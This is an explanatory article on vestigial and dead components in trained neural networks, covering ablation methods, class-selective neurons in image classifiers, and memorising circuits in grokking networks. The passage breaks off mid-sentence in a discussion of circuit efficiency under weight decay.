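# Vestigial and dead structures in trained neural networks

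## What makes a part of a neural network vestigial

A part of a neural network is vestigial if it helped the network earlier in training, no longer helps, and is still there. The term comes from anatomy. Naomi Saphra applied it to networks in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), which compares such parts to the human tailbone and argues that researchers should study a model's training history as well as the finished model. A trained network may also contain parts that never did anything, parts that duplicate one another's work, and parts that matter only on rare inputs. Removing a part of any of these kinds may cause no noticeable damage, so finding no damage doesn't show that the part was vestigial.

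### Neurons, layers and attention heads

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common choice is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron "fires" on an input when its output for that input is above zero.

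Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), holds a list of numbers for each token position, and predicts the next token from the list at the last position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, describe this list as a shared channel, the residual stream, to which each component adds its own output. Attention heads move information between positions: a head gives every position it can draw on a share of its attention, and adds a mixture weighted by those shares. MLP blocks, which hold most of what people mean by the neurons of a language model, transform each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after the last layer is

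final stream = token embeddings + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

where the embeddings are the lists with which the tokens enter the network. Since the result is a sum, an experimenter can strike out one term and leave the others standing. They will not stay quite the same, though, because later components take the altered stream as their input.

Researchers also work with circuits and features, which are units that the architecture does not define. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal numbers, often a direction in the space of values they can take, that corresponds to a concept and affects how the network handles that concept.

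### How training changes a weight

The loss is the number that training tries to lower. For a language model it is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Training loss is the loss on the examples used in training and test loss is the loss on unseen ones. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how the training loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small distance the other way. Most large training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Together they give the update

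w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a single weight, and the arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old one. L is the training loss on the current batch of examples. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the slope of L, or how much L rises per unit increase in w. The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number that sets the step size, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the first term shrinks the weight by one ten-thousandth, regardless of the data. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)w² to the loss gives the same formula, because the slope of that penalty is λw. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient term but leave the shrinking factor unchanged.

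When a weight stops affecting the loss, its gradient is zero, so the second term vanishes and only the decay still changes the weight, at a speed that depends on η and λ. If λ is zero, the weight stays where it was. Nothing in the rule deletes a neuron or a head. As *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) points out, a designer chooses the number of units before training starts, and the network keeps all of them permanently, used or not. Developing brains, by contrast, produce far more neurons than they keep, and the neurons that get too little of certain chemicals supplied by their target cells die.

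### Vestiges in animals

*A critical survey of vestigial structures in the postcranial skeletons* (Senter and Moch, 2015), a study of living mammals, defines a vestigial structure as one that has lost a major ancestral function and has usually shrunk drastically. Senter and Moch add that most biologists do not require it to be useless. The second and fourth metacarpals of a horse no longer brace a toe, but they still guide ligaments and give muscles a place to attach. The whale's pelvis no longer plays a part in locomotion, but it anchors muscles of the reproductive system. Showing that a bone is vestigial requires comparing it with the same bone in related animals. Senter and Moch looked for bones much smaller than their counterparts, then checked that three successive groups of relatives had the full-sized version. Behaviour can also be vestigial; according to a review cited in *The persistence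 and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, many arthropods that have switched to asexual reproduction still perform courtship and mating behaviour long afterwards.

Likewise, a vestigial part of a neural network may still be slightly useful, and it may still be active. Anatomists must usually infer an ancestor from its other descendants, but researchers can experiment directly on earlier versions of a network if someone saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made during training.

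### Vestigial, dead, dormant, redundant

A *vestigial* component is one that lowered the loss earlier in training, no longer does, and is still present. This is stricter than the anatomical usage, which allows a minor remaining function, as in the horse's splint bones (reduced metacarpals). An attention head that has lost its main function but still lowers the loss slightly is a borderline case. It seems better to give the size of the remaining effect than to argue over the label.

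A *dead* neuron outputs zero on every input in a large and varied sample. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron's inputs are never negative, its starting weights are −0.5 and −0.2, and its bias is −0.1. Its weighted sum is always negative, so it outputs zero even before training begins. Training cannot make it active, because small changes to its weights leave the output at zero, which makes the gradient zero, and weight decay only shrinks the weights and bias towards zero without changing their signs.

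A *dormant* component is nearly inactive on most inputs but can be active on some. For example, a neuron that fired only on Welsh text would be indistinguishable from a dead one in a sample of a thousand English documents. This is why the definition of "dead" requires a varied sample, and why any count of dead neurons applies only to the sample used.

Removing a *redundant* component hurts performance little because other components already do the same work or take it over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

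Lastly, a *by-product* is a structure that never lowered the loss itself but arose from something that did. Biologists call this a spandrel. An MLP block applies the same weights at every position, as Barez and colleagues note, so if a feature lowers the loss at the end of a sentence, the network may well compute it in the middle too, where it doesn't improve the prediction.

"Dead" describes a neuron's current activity, while "vestigial" describes its history, so a neuron can be one without the other. The neuron with the three negative numbers is dead but not vestigial, because it isn't left over from anything. Geneticists draw a similar line between DNA that never coded for anything and a pseudogene, the disabled remains of a working gene. A neuron that lowered the loss for the first thousand steps and then stopped firing would be both dead and vestigial. A vestigial neuron can also fire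 strongly. In an interview in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra's candidate is a neuron in an image classifier that responds strongly to a single class, such as cats. Redundancy is a separate property, since two heads that do the same necessary job are both redundant even though the network needs that job done.

### Ablation and its limits

The standard test of whether a component matters is ablation, which means replacing the component's output with something else, running the rest of the network as usual, and comparing the result with the original network's.

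ΔL = L(component's output replaced) − L(network intact)

A positive ΔL means the network did better with the component's real output than with the replacement. The experimenter has to choose that replacement. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a different input.

Setting a component's output to zero and setting it to its mean can give different results. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every input. It carries no information, but later layers have adjusted to the constant 5, so setting it to zero may do serious damage, while setting it to its mean changes nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024)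 explains that zeroing is the harsher test because removing even an irrelevant part can push the inputs of later, relevant parts outside the range they had in training. In that paper's experiments, more components had to be kept to maintain good performance under zero ablation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the damage done by deleting information from the damage done by feeding later parts a misleading value. They substitute the constant that gives the lowest loss, which keeps the second kind of damage as small as a constant can.

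An ablation that hurts performance may exaggerate a part's importance. When looking for vestigial structures, underestimating a part's importance is the more dangerous error, because an ablation can be harmless for several reasons other than the part being useless.

A part may appear to do nothing because the test inputs include few or none of the cases where it matters. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 2 on one token in a hundred thousand and has no effect elsewhere. Removing it raises the average loss by 0.00002, too little for an ordinary evaluation to detect, even though the head is useful on those rare tokens. Barez and colleagues observe that components outside the main circuit for a behaviour may still handle edge cases or make the computation more robust.

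A useful part can also look vestigial because other parts compensate when it is removed. Suppose two heads supply the same information and the network needs only one of them. Ablating either might leave the loss at 1.0, while ablating both raises it to 2.5. An experimenter who tests heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual heads for this kind of compensation, on the tokens where each head's direct contribution was in its top 2 per cent, and found it in many later layers of several models. The paper calls the effect imperfect and noisy, and it varied from head to head, so a single-head result can't be corrected by a standard amount. Ablating suspected substitutes together is better, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

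Any claim that a part is useless also needs to name the loss used to judge it. A part that stores particular training examples lowers the training loss but may leave the test loss unchanged or even raise it. Such a part looks useless when judged on unseen data, but it is not a leftover that training has stopped maintaining, because gradient descent works on the training loss.

### Three questions for every case

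A component is vestigial if it helped the network earlier in training, the network loses nothing without it now, and the current component is the same one that helped before. Published evidence often addresses only the second condition. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, an argument for studying training dynamics, that most circuit analysis examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint.

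The direct way to test whether a part of a network helped earlier in training is to ablate it in an earlier checkpoint, because ablating it in the finished network cannot show this. A related experiment alters training so that the part forms sooner or never forms. Barez and colleagues describe one such experiment on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer was enough to build the mechanism, and one-layer models gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop. If a part is instead prevented from forming, the network may find another way to do the same task. That result would show that the part was dispensable, but it would leave open whether the part was useful in the networks that did have it.

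Ablation tests whether removing the part harms the network now. The cautions above apply, and a small ΔL also needs a baseline, because removing almost any part of a network raises its loss at least slightly. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing ΔL with the effect of ablating random components of matched size.

People tend to overlook that a function can move from one attention head to another during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traced which heads carry the number of the subject (singular or plural) to the point where the model must choose a verb. In Pythia-1b, an openly released model with about a billion weights, heads 7 and 2 of layer 15 did nearly all of this early in training. By step 18,000, head 7 of layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so to the end, with head 2 of layer 15 contributing less. None of the models examined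 had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000. It would be too early to call head 7 of layer 15 vestigial on this evidence, because the measurements cover only the one function it lost, not its effect on the model's whole loss.

This kind of turnover does not necessarily change how a circuit computes its result. Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed a circuit that picks out the right name in a sentence about two people, and found that heads joined and left it without a dramatic shift in the algorithm. Some heads keep a role once they take it on. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared three models of about a billion weights each and found that the membership of the induction circuit changed substantially during training. Heads that direct their attention to the first token, however, never left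 their group, which grew from 7 to 63 heads in the Pythia model.

Features are harder to track because they have no fixed location in the network. The direction that represents a concept drifts during training, and Barez and colleagues warn that a detector fitted at one checkpoint degrades at another. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) addresses this by fitting a single dictionary of features to two or three checkpoints at once, so that each feature's strength can be measured at every checkpoint. A feature can then be shared between checkpoints or specific to one. Only a feature that is still present can be vestigial, which rules out those that are strong early and absent later.

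## Class-selective neurons in an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and gives a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Saphra's candidate for a vestigial neuron comes from such a network. It is a class-selective neuron, meaning that it responds strongly to a single class. Trained classifiers contain many of these neurons, even in layers far from the output. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) argue that the ones far from the output are left over from the first few epochs, or passes through the training images. Two of the five authors, Ari Morcos and Matthew Leavitt, had already found that networks can do without much of their class selectivity, which made it puzzling that networks learn it at all.

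### The selectivity index

These experiments mostly use convolutional networks. A convolutional layer is a set of channels, each of which applies the same small group of weights at every position in the image. Ranadive and colleagues count a channel as one neuron and average its output over all positions, which gives one number per image. Averaging again over all images of a class gives the neuron's mean response to that class. The selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience, compares the highest of these means with the average for the other classes:

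SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

Here μ_max is the neuron's highest mean response to any class, μ_rest is its mean response to all the other classes, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when the neuron is dead. A neuron with a mean response of 3 to its top class and 1 to the rest has an index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

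A neuron with a low index may still carry a lot of information. If a neuron outputs 1 for half of 1,000 classes and 0 for the rest, its index is only about 0.33, although its output halves the number of classes the picture could belong to. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's output narrows down the class. The results were similar. Values from different papers are not always comparable, because some researchers use variants of the formula. *Feature contamination* (2024), for instance, replaces μ_rest with the mean over all classes, including the favoured one.

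### Removing or suppressing selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues set one neuron at a time to zero and compared the damage with the neuron's selectivity index. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

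They replaced neurons' outputs with zero because, in their CIFAR-10 networks, substituting a neuron's mean output did more damage. In the language-model experiments described earlier, by contrast, zeroing did more damage. Choosing zero makes neurons in general look more dispensable, but they used it for selective and unselective neurons alike.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that redundancy can make the removal of single neurons misleading, and that ablating a finished network cannot show whether it needed selectivity in order to learn. They therefore trained networks with an extra term in the loss:

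loss = classification loss − α · (average SI)

A negative α turns the term into a penalty on selectivity. With α = −1, the term adds 0.35 to the loss of a network whose average selectivity index is 0.35, so gradient descent lowers selectivity along with classification error.

In ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a penalty on class selectivity cut the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. A stronger penalty cut the index to 0.12 and left accuracy no different from that of an unpenalised network. Accuracy fell when the index dropped below about 0.10. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity, by making α positive, reduced accuracy even at the smallest value tested.

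A network might satisfy the penalty by spreading its selectivity across combinations of neurons, where an index computed for each neuron separately would miss it. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the most selective combinations. In most layers, the penalty also lowered the highest selectivity they found, though it had little effect in the last two convolutional layers. They concluded that the penalty suppresses selectivity rather than merely hiding it.

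### Selectivity over the course of training

To find out when selectivity appears, Ranadive and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs, each starting from different random weights. They used batches of 256 images, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001. ResNet-50 has four successive modules, numbered 4 to 7 in the paper, each with more channels than the one before. Each layer within a module has a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. After every epoch, they computed the selectivity index of every channel on 50,000 validation images, which the network had not trained on.

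The average index rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. Extra checkpoints within that epoch show the rise after 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of the way through. In modules 4, 5 and 6, selectivity fell quickly over the next few epochs and levelled off at about 0.4 in module 6 and between 0.2 and 0.3 in modules 4 and 5. In module 7, next to the output, it stayed at about 0.7.

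Ranadive and colleagues treat the selectivity that remains in modules 4 to 6 as vestigial. Part of it may not need a historical explanation, because μ_max is by definition the highest of a thousand class means. The index is therefore above zero for almost any neuron that fires, including one with random weights.

To test whether the selective neurons had a function, the researchers switched off increasing numbers of a module's channels at different points in training, starting with the most selective. As a control, they also switched off channels in random order. They rescaled accuracy at each epoch so that early and late networks could be compared. In modules 4 and 6, removing the most selective channels did more damage in the early epochs than later on. This effect was strongest in module 6 and less clear in module 5. Random removal did roughly the same damage at every epoch, so the early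 effect is not simply due to networks being more fragile early in training.

However, at every epoch in these three modules, removing the most selective channels reduced overall accuracy less than removing the same number of random channels. Selective neurons in these modules therefore matter more early in training than they do later, but still less than randomly chosen ones. Module 7 was the only one where removing selective channels did more harm than removing random ones, as one would expect in layers that have to tell the classes apart for the output.

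Ranadive and colleagues also propose a reason for the early rise. They compared modules using centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely two layers match in which images they represent as similar. Module 4 resembled the final layers closely in the first few epochs and much less afterwards. They take this as a sign that the network is nearly linear early in training, so that its layers do little more than rescale and mix their inputs. In such a network, a crude class-selective signal from an early layer could pass through the skip connections to the output almost unchanged and provide a rough answer.

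This account is speculative, as the paper states. The alignment score does not measure linearity directly, and skip connections make neighbouring layers somewhat alike from the start. Robinson (2025) found that neurons with brain-like specialisation can emerge in layers without nonlinear activation functions, which gives some outside support to the idea that specialised neurons don't need a nonlinear network. However, brain-like specialisation is a different property from class selectivity.

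### Penalising selectivity at different times

The paper's most important experiment applies Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to modules 4 to 6, with α = −20, and varies the epoch at which it begins. When the penalty began at epoch 0, before any training, it prevented the early peak, and both training and validation accuracy stayed well below normal. When it began at epoch 5, after the peak, the network did almost as well as an unpenalised one. Starting it at any epoch from 1 to 4 did equally little harm, so the sensitive period seems to be the first epoch. Most of these runs lasted 20 epochs instead of the full 90, so the effect on final accuracy is less certain.

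With a weak penalty (α = −1), the starting epoch made little difference. At α = −5, networks penalized from epoch 0 performed worse than those penalized from epoch 5, and the gap was large at α = −10 and −20. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs also reduced accuracy, so Ranadive and colleagues infer that the network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity on its own.

Networks can recover from losing the early peak in selectivity. When the researchers applied the penalty for the first four epochs and then lifted it, the network regained its lost accuracy by about epoch 20. When they left it on for 60 epochs, the network never caught up. Lasting harm occurred only when the penalty covered the first epoch and then stayed on. The paper calls early selectivity "necessary" for successful training, but this result suggests that a network can train successfully without it, only more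 slowly. Selectivity may instead have surged late, after the penalty was lifted, which the accuracy figures cannot rule out.

The first epoch may also be sensitive to any strong disturbance. Achille and colleagues (2018), whose work the paper cites, found that corrupted data early in training permanently damaged a network's performance. The penalty here was strong. With α = −20, an average index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, while a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A useful control would be an equally strong penalty, also from epoch 0, on some property unrelated to class. If that did the same harm, the original experiment would be evidence about early training in general and not about selectivity.

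Networks penalized for selectivity from epoch 0 predicted a few classes too often early in training. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network without selective neurons has trouble learning at first and overfits to a few classes. But networks rewarded for selectivity showed the same imbalance, so the imbalance could equally be a symptom of disturbed training.

The late penalty is good evidence that the network can do without what the index measures. It is weaker evidence that the network can do without the class information in these neurons, because a neuron's index can fall without any loss of that information. For example, if the neuron with mean responses of 3 and 1 had 10 added to its output on every image, the means would become 13 and 11, and the index would drop from 0.5 to 0.08. The difference between the classes would still be 2, and the next layer could subtract the constant.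 Leavitt and Morcos's search would have detected such a shift, because they shifted each output down to a minimum of zero before computing the index. Ranadive and colleagues, who used a much stronger penalty on a different network, report no such check.

### Vestigial neurons or a vestigial property

Ranadive and colleagues report averages over layers and modules, which cannot show whether the neurons that helped early on are the ones that remain selective. Suppose four neurons have selectivity indices of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 at the peak, and their average later falls from 0.6 to 0.4. All four might have ended at 0.4, or they might have ended at 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. In the second case, the neurons that are selective in the finished network became so after the peak and are not left over from it.

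An average over all neurons can hide opposite trends in different groups. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compared neurons that have close counterparts in other models with those that don't. In two families of vision models, the share of neurons that respond to a single concept grew with model size in the first group and shrank in the second. These trends are across models of different sizes, but the same could happen as a single model trains.

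Checking whether the same neurons stay selective throughout training would take little extra work, because each channel keeps its place in the network and the researchers already computed a selectivity index for every channel at every epoch. They could correlate the early values with the late ones. Recording each neuron's favoured class would also show whether a neuron that responded most to cats early in training still does later.

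The ablation results also don't rule out a present function, because overall accuracy can hide the effect of a neuron that serves one class out of 1,000. If removing a Labrador neuron cut accuracy on Labradors from 80 to 40 per cent and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.04 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues (2018), in work that Leavitt and Morcos discuss, found that removing selective neurons can reduce accuracy on particular classes while gains on other classes keep overall accuracy steady. Less selective neurons affect many classes at once, so removing them would probably lower overall accuracy more, even if the selective neurons were useful.

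Measuring effects on each class can lead to a different conclusion. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) silenced neurons in a general-purpose audio model, including 26 specific to both classical music and jazz. Silencing class-specific neurons affected genre classification more than silencing randomly chosen ones. This doesn't refute the ImageNet experiments, which used a different model, kind of data and way of picking neurons, but it shows why results for each class would be useful.

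On present evidence, "vestigial" describes the selectivity more accurately than it describes the neurons. The penalty experiments suppress selectivity but leave the channels in place, and the networks still work almost as well. The paper does not show that the channels themselves have become useless. A channel with a selectivity index of 0.3 responds to many classes besides the one that activates it most, and it may well have functions unrelated to its selectivity. The evidence that selectivity was useful early in training rests mainly on the epoch-0 penalty experiment, which is subject to the doubts described above.

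### Evidence from other networks

Ranadive and colleagues list their reliance on ResNet-50 and ImageNet as a limitation, but they repeated part of the work on the smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34. In those networks, the early rise appeared only in modules 6 and 7. Modules 4 and 5 settled at about the same levels as in ResNet-50 without peaking first, which makes it harder to interpret their remaining selectivity as left over from a peak. A penalty from epoch 0 still did more harm than one from epoch 5 in both networks. Module 6 is the best candidate for a vestige because it shows the early rise in all three networks and the clearest ablation effect in ResNet-50.

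Leavitt and Morcos also found that VGG16, a convolutional network without skip connections, can do without much of its selectivity. If the shortcut explanation is right, the early peak should be weaker in such a network, where early signals have no direct path to the output. Measuring VGG16's selectivity at each epoch would test both the explanation and whether the early peak generalizes.

The closest comparison in transformers involves a simpler kind of selectivity, a preference for edges at a particular angle. *IRIS* (2026) followed neurons with this preference through the public checkpoints of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer. The early layers, where the preference is strongest, settled very early in training. The deep layers lost it gradually over many epochs as they came to represent image content. Class selectivity in ResNet-50's middle layers fell more quickly, within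 a few epochs of its peak.

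## Memorising circuits after grokking

What class-selective neurons do for an image classifier early in training is hard to establish. A circuit's early function is easier to see in a network that memorises its training examples before it learns the rule behind them. At first, such a network answers every training example correctly but fails on unseen ones. If training continues long enough, test accuracy may rise to match training accuracy, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Memorised answers have no obvious use once the network has learned the rule, so the circuit that supplied them is a good candidate for a vestige.

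Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a small transformer as it groks. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it to add modulo 113, where totals wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the training set was a random 30 per cent of them. Each epoch was one step of gradient descent on the whole training set. The learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay was 1, so the decay shrank every weight by a thousandth at each step. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 per cent, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

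### How the network adds

The finished network adds by rotation. Its embedding turns the number a into a point on a circle with coordinates cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa). Here wₖ = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number, the frequency. Raising a by one moves the point by k/113 of a turn. The attention and MLP layers combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

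The last step gives each possible answer c a logit, a score that the network converts into a probability. To a good approximation,

logit(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where αₖ is the strength of frequency k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113, and either one amounts to a whole number of turns.

A single frequency would not clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two rules it out. Nanda and colleagues found five of these key frequencies in their main network. Four more networks, started from different random weights, each used a different set of three or four.

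No comparable formula exists for the memorised answers, so researchers have to measure memorisation indirectly, as the part of the output that the rule does not account for.

### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues used the rule to build two measures they could compute at any point in training. They split the network's logits, taken over all possible sums, into waves of different frequencies. The restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the key-frequency waves that depend on a + b remain. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those waves are removed.

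The excluded loss should be low if the network is answering from memory. There is no reason for memorised answers to depend on a few particular frequencies, so deleting those frequencies hardly affects them. If the network is using the rule, the same deletion should make its answers much worse. The main network's training had three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
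|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The excluded loss was low at epoch 1,400, meaning the network got its training answers right with the key frequencies removed. This shows that the memorising circuit was useful at that stage. Most suspected vestiges lack this kind of evidence from ablation at an earlier checkpoint.

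During circuit formation, the training loss barely changed while the excluded loss rose, so the network was relying less on memory and more on the rule. Test accuracy did not yet improve because the memorising circuit was still adding wrong answers to the output on unseen sums. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the key frequencies, accuracy improved well before the intact network's did. The sudden jump in test accuracy came when the network lost its memorised answers, some time after it had learned the rule. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply in clean-up, which suggests that weight decay was the cause.

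The other four networks went through the same phases. All five had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

### What is left after clean-up

In the finished main network, deleting everything from the logits except the key frequencies lowered the test loss by 70 per cent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. The same deletion lowered it by 70 to 74 per cent in the other four networks. Deleting the key frequencies instead raised the loss of those four to between 6.5 and 11, worse than the 4.7 expected from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

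The finished network therefore still contains something besides the rule, and this remainder slightly worsens its predictions on unseen sums. With a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the network gives all the wrong answers together a probability of about one in four million. Without the remainder, that probability would be about one in fourteen million. The difference does not affect accuracy.

The remainder may be a by-product of the rule circuit rather than a remnant of the memorising circuit. A ReLU neuron cuts off the negative part of its input, and cutting off part of a wave creates extra waves at other frequencies. A network that computed the rule without ever having memorised anything would produce them too. Nanda and colleagues also restricted the MLP neurons to the waves in a + b that the rule needs, which lowered the loss by 77 per cent, slightly more than the deletion at the output did. This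 suggests that some of the interference is at the key frequencies themselves and comes from the rule circuit.

As a rough comparison, networks trained on 60 per cent or more of all sums generalised at once, without a long memorising phase. The formula for the logits explained 96, 99, 64 and 99 per cent of their variation at data fractions of 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent. It explained 95 and 91 per cent for the networks trained on 40 and 50 per cent, which did grok. This is weak evidence because there was only one network at each fraction, but it shows that the rule can fail to explain part of a network's output even when the network had no long memorising phase.

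Weight decay is another reason to doubt that the remainder is an unused leftover. A weight that received no gradient after clean-up ended at epoch 14,000 would shrink by a thousandth at each of the remaining 26,000 steps, to about e⁻²⁶ of its size. The gradient must therefore have helped maintain anything still measurable at epoch 40,000. The remainder may help compute the rule, or it may lower the loss on the training examples while raising it slightly on the others. The deletion figures are for test loss, so they cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

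The same reasoning applies to the main network's embedding, which contains six strong frequencies, although the later layers make significant use of only five. Such strong weight decay would have removed the sixth unless it still had some small effect on the training loss, even though it looks like a frequency that the network learned and then stopped using.

### Why one circuit displaces the other

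*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains clean-up by comparing how much weight the two circuits need. A network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its training loss by raising the right logit further above the others, but this normally requires larger weights, and weight decay pushes weights down. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. When two circuits give the same answers on the training data, training can reduce the weight-decay penalty without losing accuracy by strengthening the more efficient circuit and letting the other shrink.

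Grokking also requires the more efficient circuit to be learned more slowly. In a simulation with one memorising and one generalising circuit, test loss fell late when the generalising circuit was more efficient and was learned more slowly. It fell immediately when the two circuits were learned at equal speed, and never fell when the generalising circuit was less efficient.

A circuit that uses the rule needs the same weight norm however many sums the training set contains, while a memorising circuit needs a larger norm for each extra example. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that almost all of their output came from the rule. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, and the others did not. The results varied a good deal with the random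 starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some of the networks that used the rule.

There should therefore be a critical training set size below which memorising is more efficient than using the general rule. Varma and colleagues used this to predict an effect they named ungrokking. They trained a network on every possible sum until it had learned the rule, then continued training it on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The rule still gave the right answers for the subset, but memorising them was more efficient, so training discarded the circuit that implemented the rule.

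The final test accuracy after ungrokking did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The efficiency theory predicts this, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. The theory fits less well with an earlier result from Nanda and colleagues, whose networks, trained with a modulus of 53, never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. The researchers took this to mean that removing a small memorising circuit takes stronger decay. Under the efficiency theory, the networks with weaker decay may just have needed longer training.

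Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and the theory allows a network to end up with either one or both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six finished with what they call semi-grokking, a late rise to only partial test accuracy, which was 83 per cent in one case. Many others stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In a semi-grokked network, the memorising circuit still supplies part of the output that keeps the training loss low, so it is not a leftover.

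### An illustration with two circuits

Weight decay might remove the less efficient circuit or only shrink it, depending on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why.

Suppose that a circuit's output is of degree k in its weights, which means that doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2ᵏ. An input that passes through one weight matrix gives k = 1, and two matrices in succession give k = 2. To produce an output of o instead of 1, every weight has to grow by a factor of o^(1/k). The squared norm, which is what weight decay penalises, is then

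cost = c · o^(2/k)

where c is the squared norm needed for an output of 1. Let c be 4 for the memorising circuit and 1 for the rule. The two outputs must add up to 1 on the training examples, and m is the share that the memorising circuit supplies.

With k = 1, the total penalty is 4m² + (1 − m)². Its slope, 8m − 2(1 − m), is zero at m = 0.2, so the penalty is lowest when the memorising circuit produces 20 per cent of the output. The total is then 0.8, compared with 1 for the rule circuit alone. Keeping a little memorising lowers the total because small outputs add very little penalty. The first hundredth adds 0.0004 and reduces the rule circuit's penalty by about 0.02.

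With k = 2, the total penalty is 4m + (1 − m), or 1 + 3m. Each unit of output that comes from memory adds 4 and removes only 1, however large m is, so the total is lowest at m = 0 and the memorising circuit disappears.

With k = 3 the penalty is again lowest at m = 0, but a network that starts out memorising may not get there. Moving the first hundredth of the output from the memorising circuit to the rule lowers the memorising circuit's penalty by about 0.027 but raises the rule's by about 0.046. The total penalty rises before it falls, so weight decay alone would not start the change.

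Varma and colleagues prove a general version of the first two results. They write κ for the degree and P for the norm of a circuit at output 1, so κ corresponds to k, and P² to c. For any number of circuits that give identical outputs on the training examples, the optimum under ordinary weight decay has only the most efficient circuit if κ is 2 or more. If κ is below 2, every circuit remains, with a share proportional to

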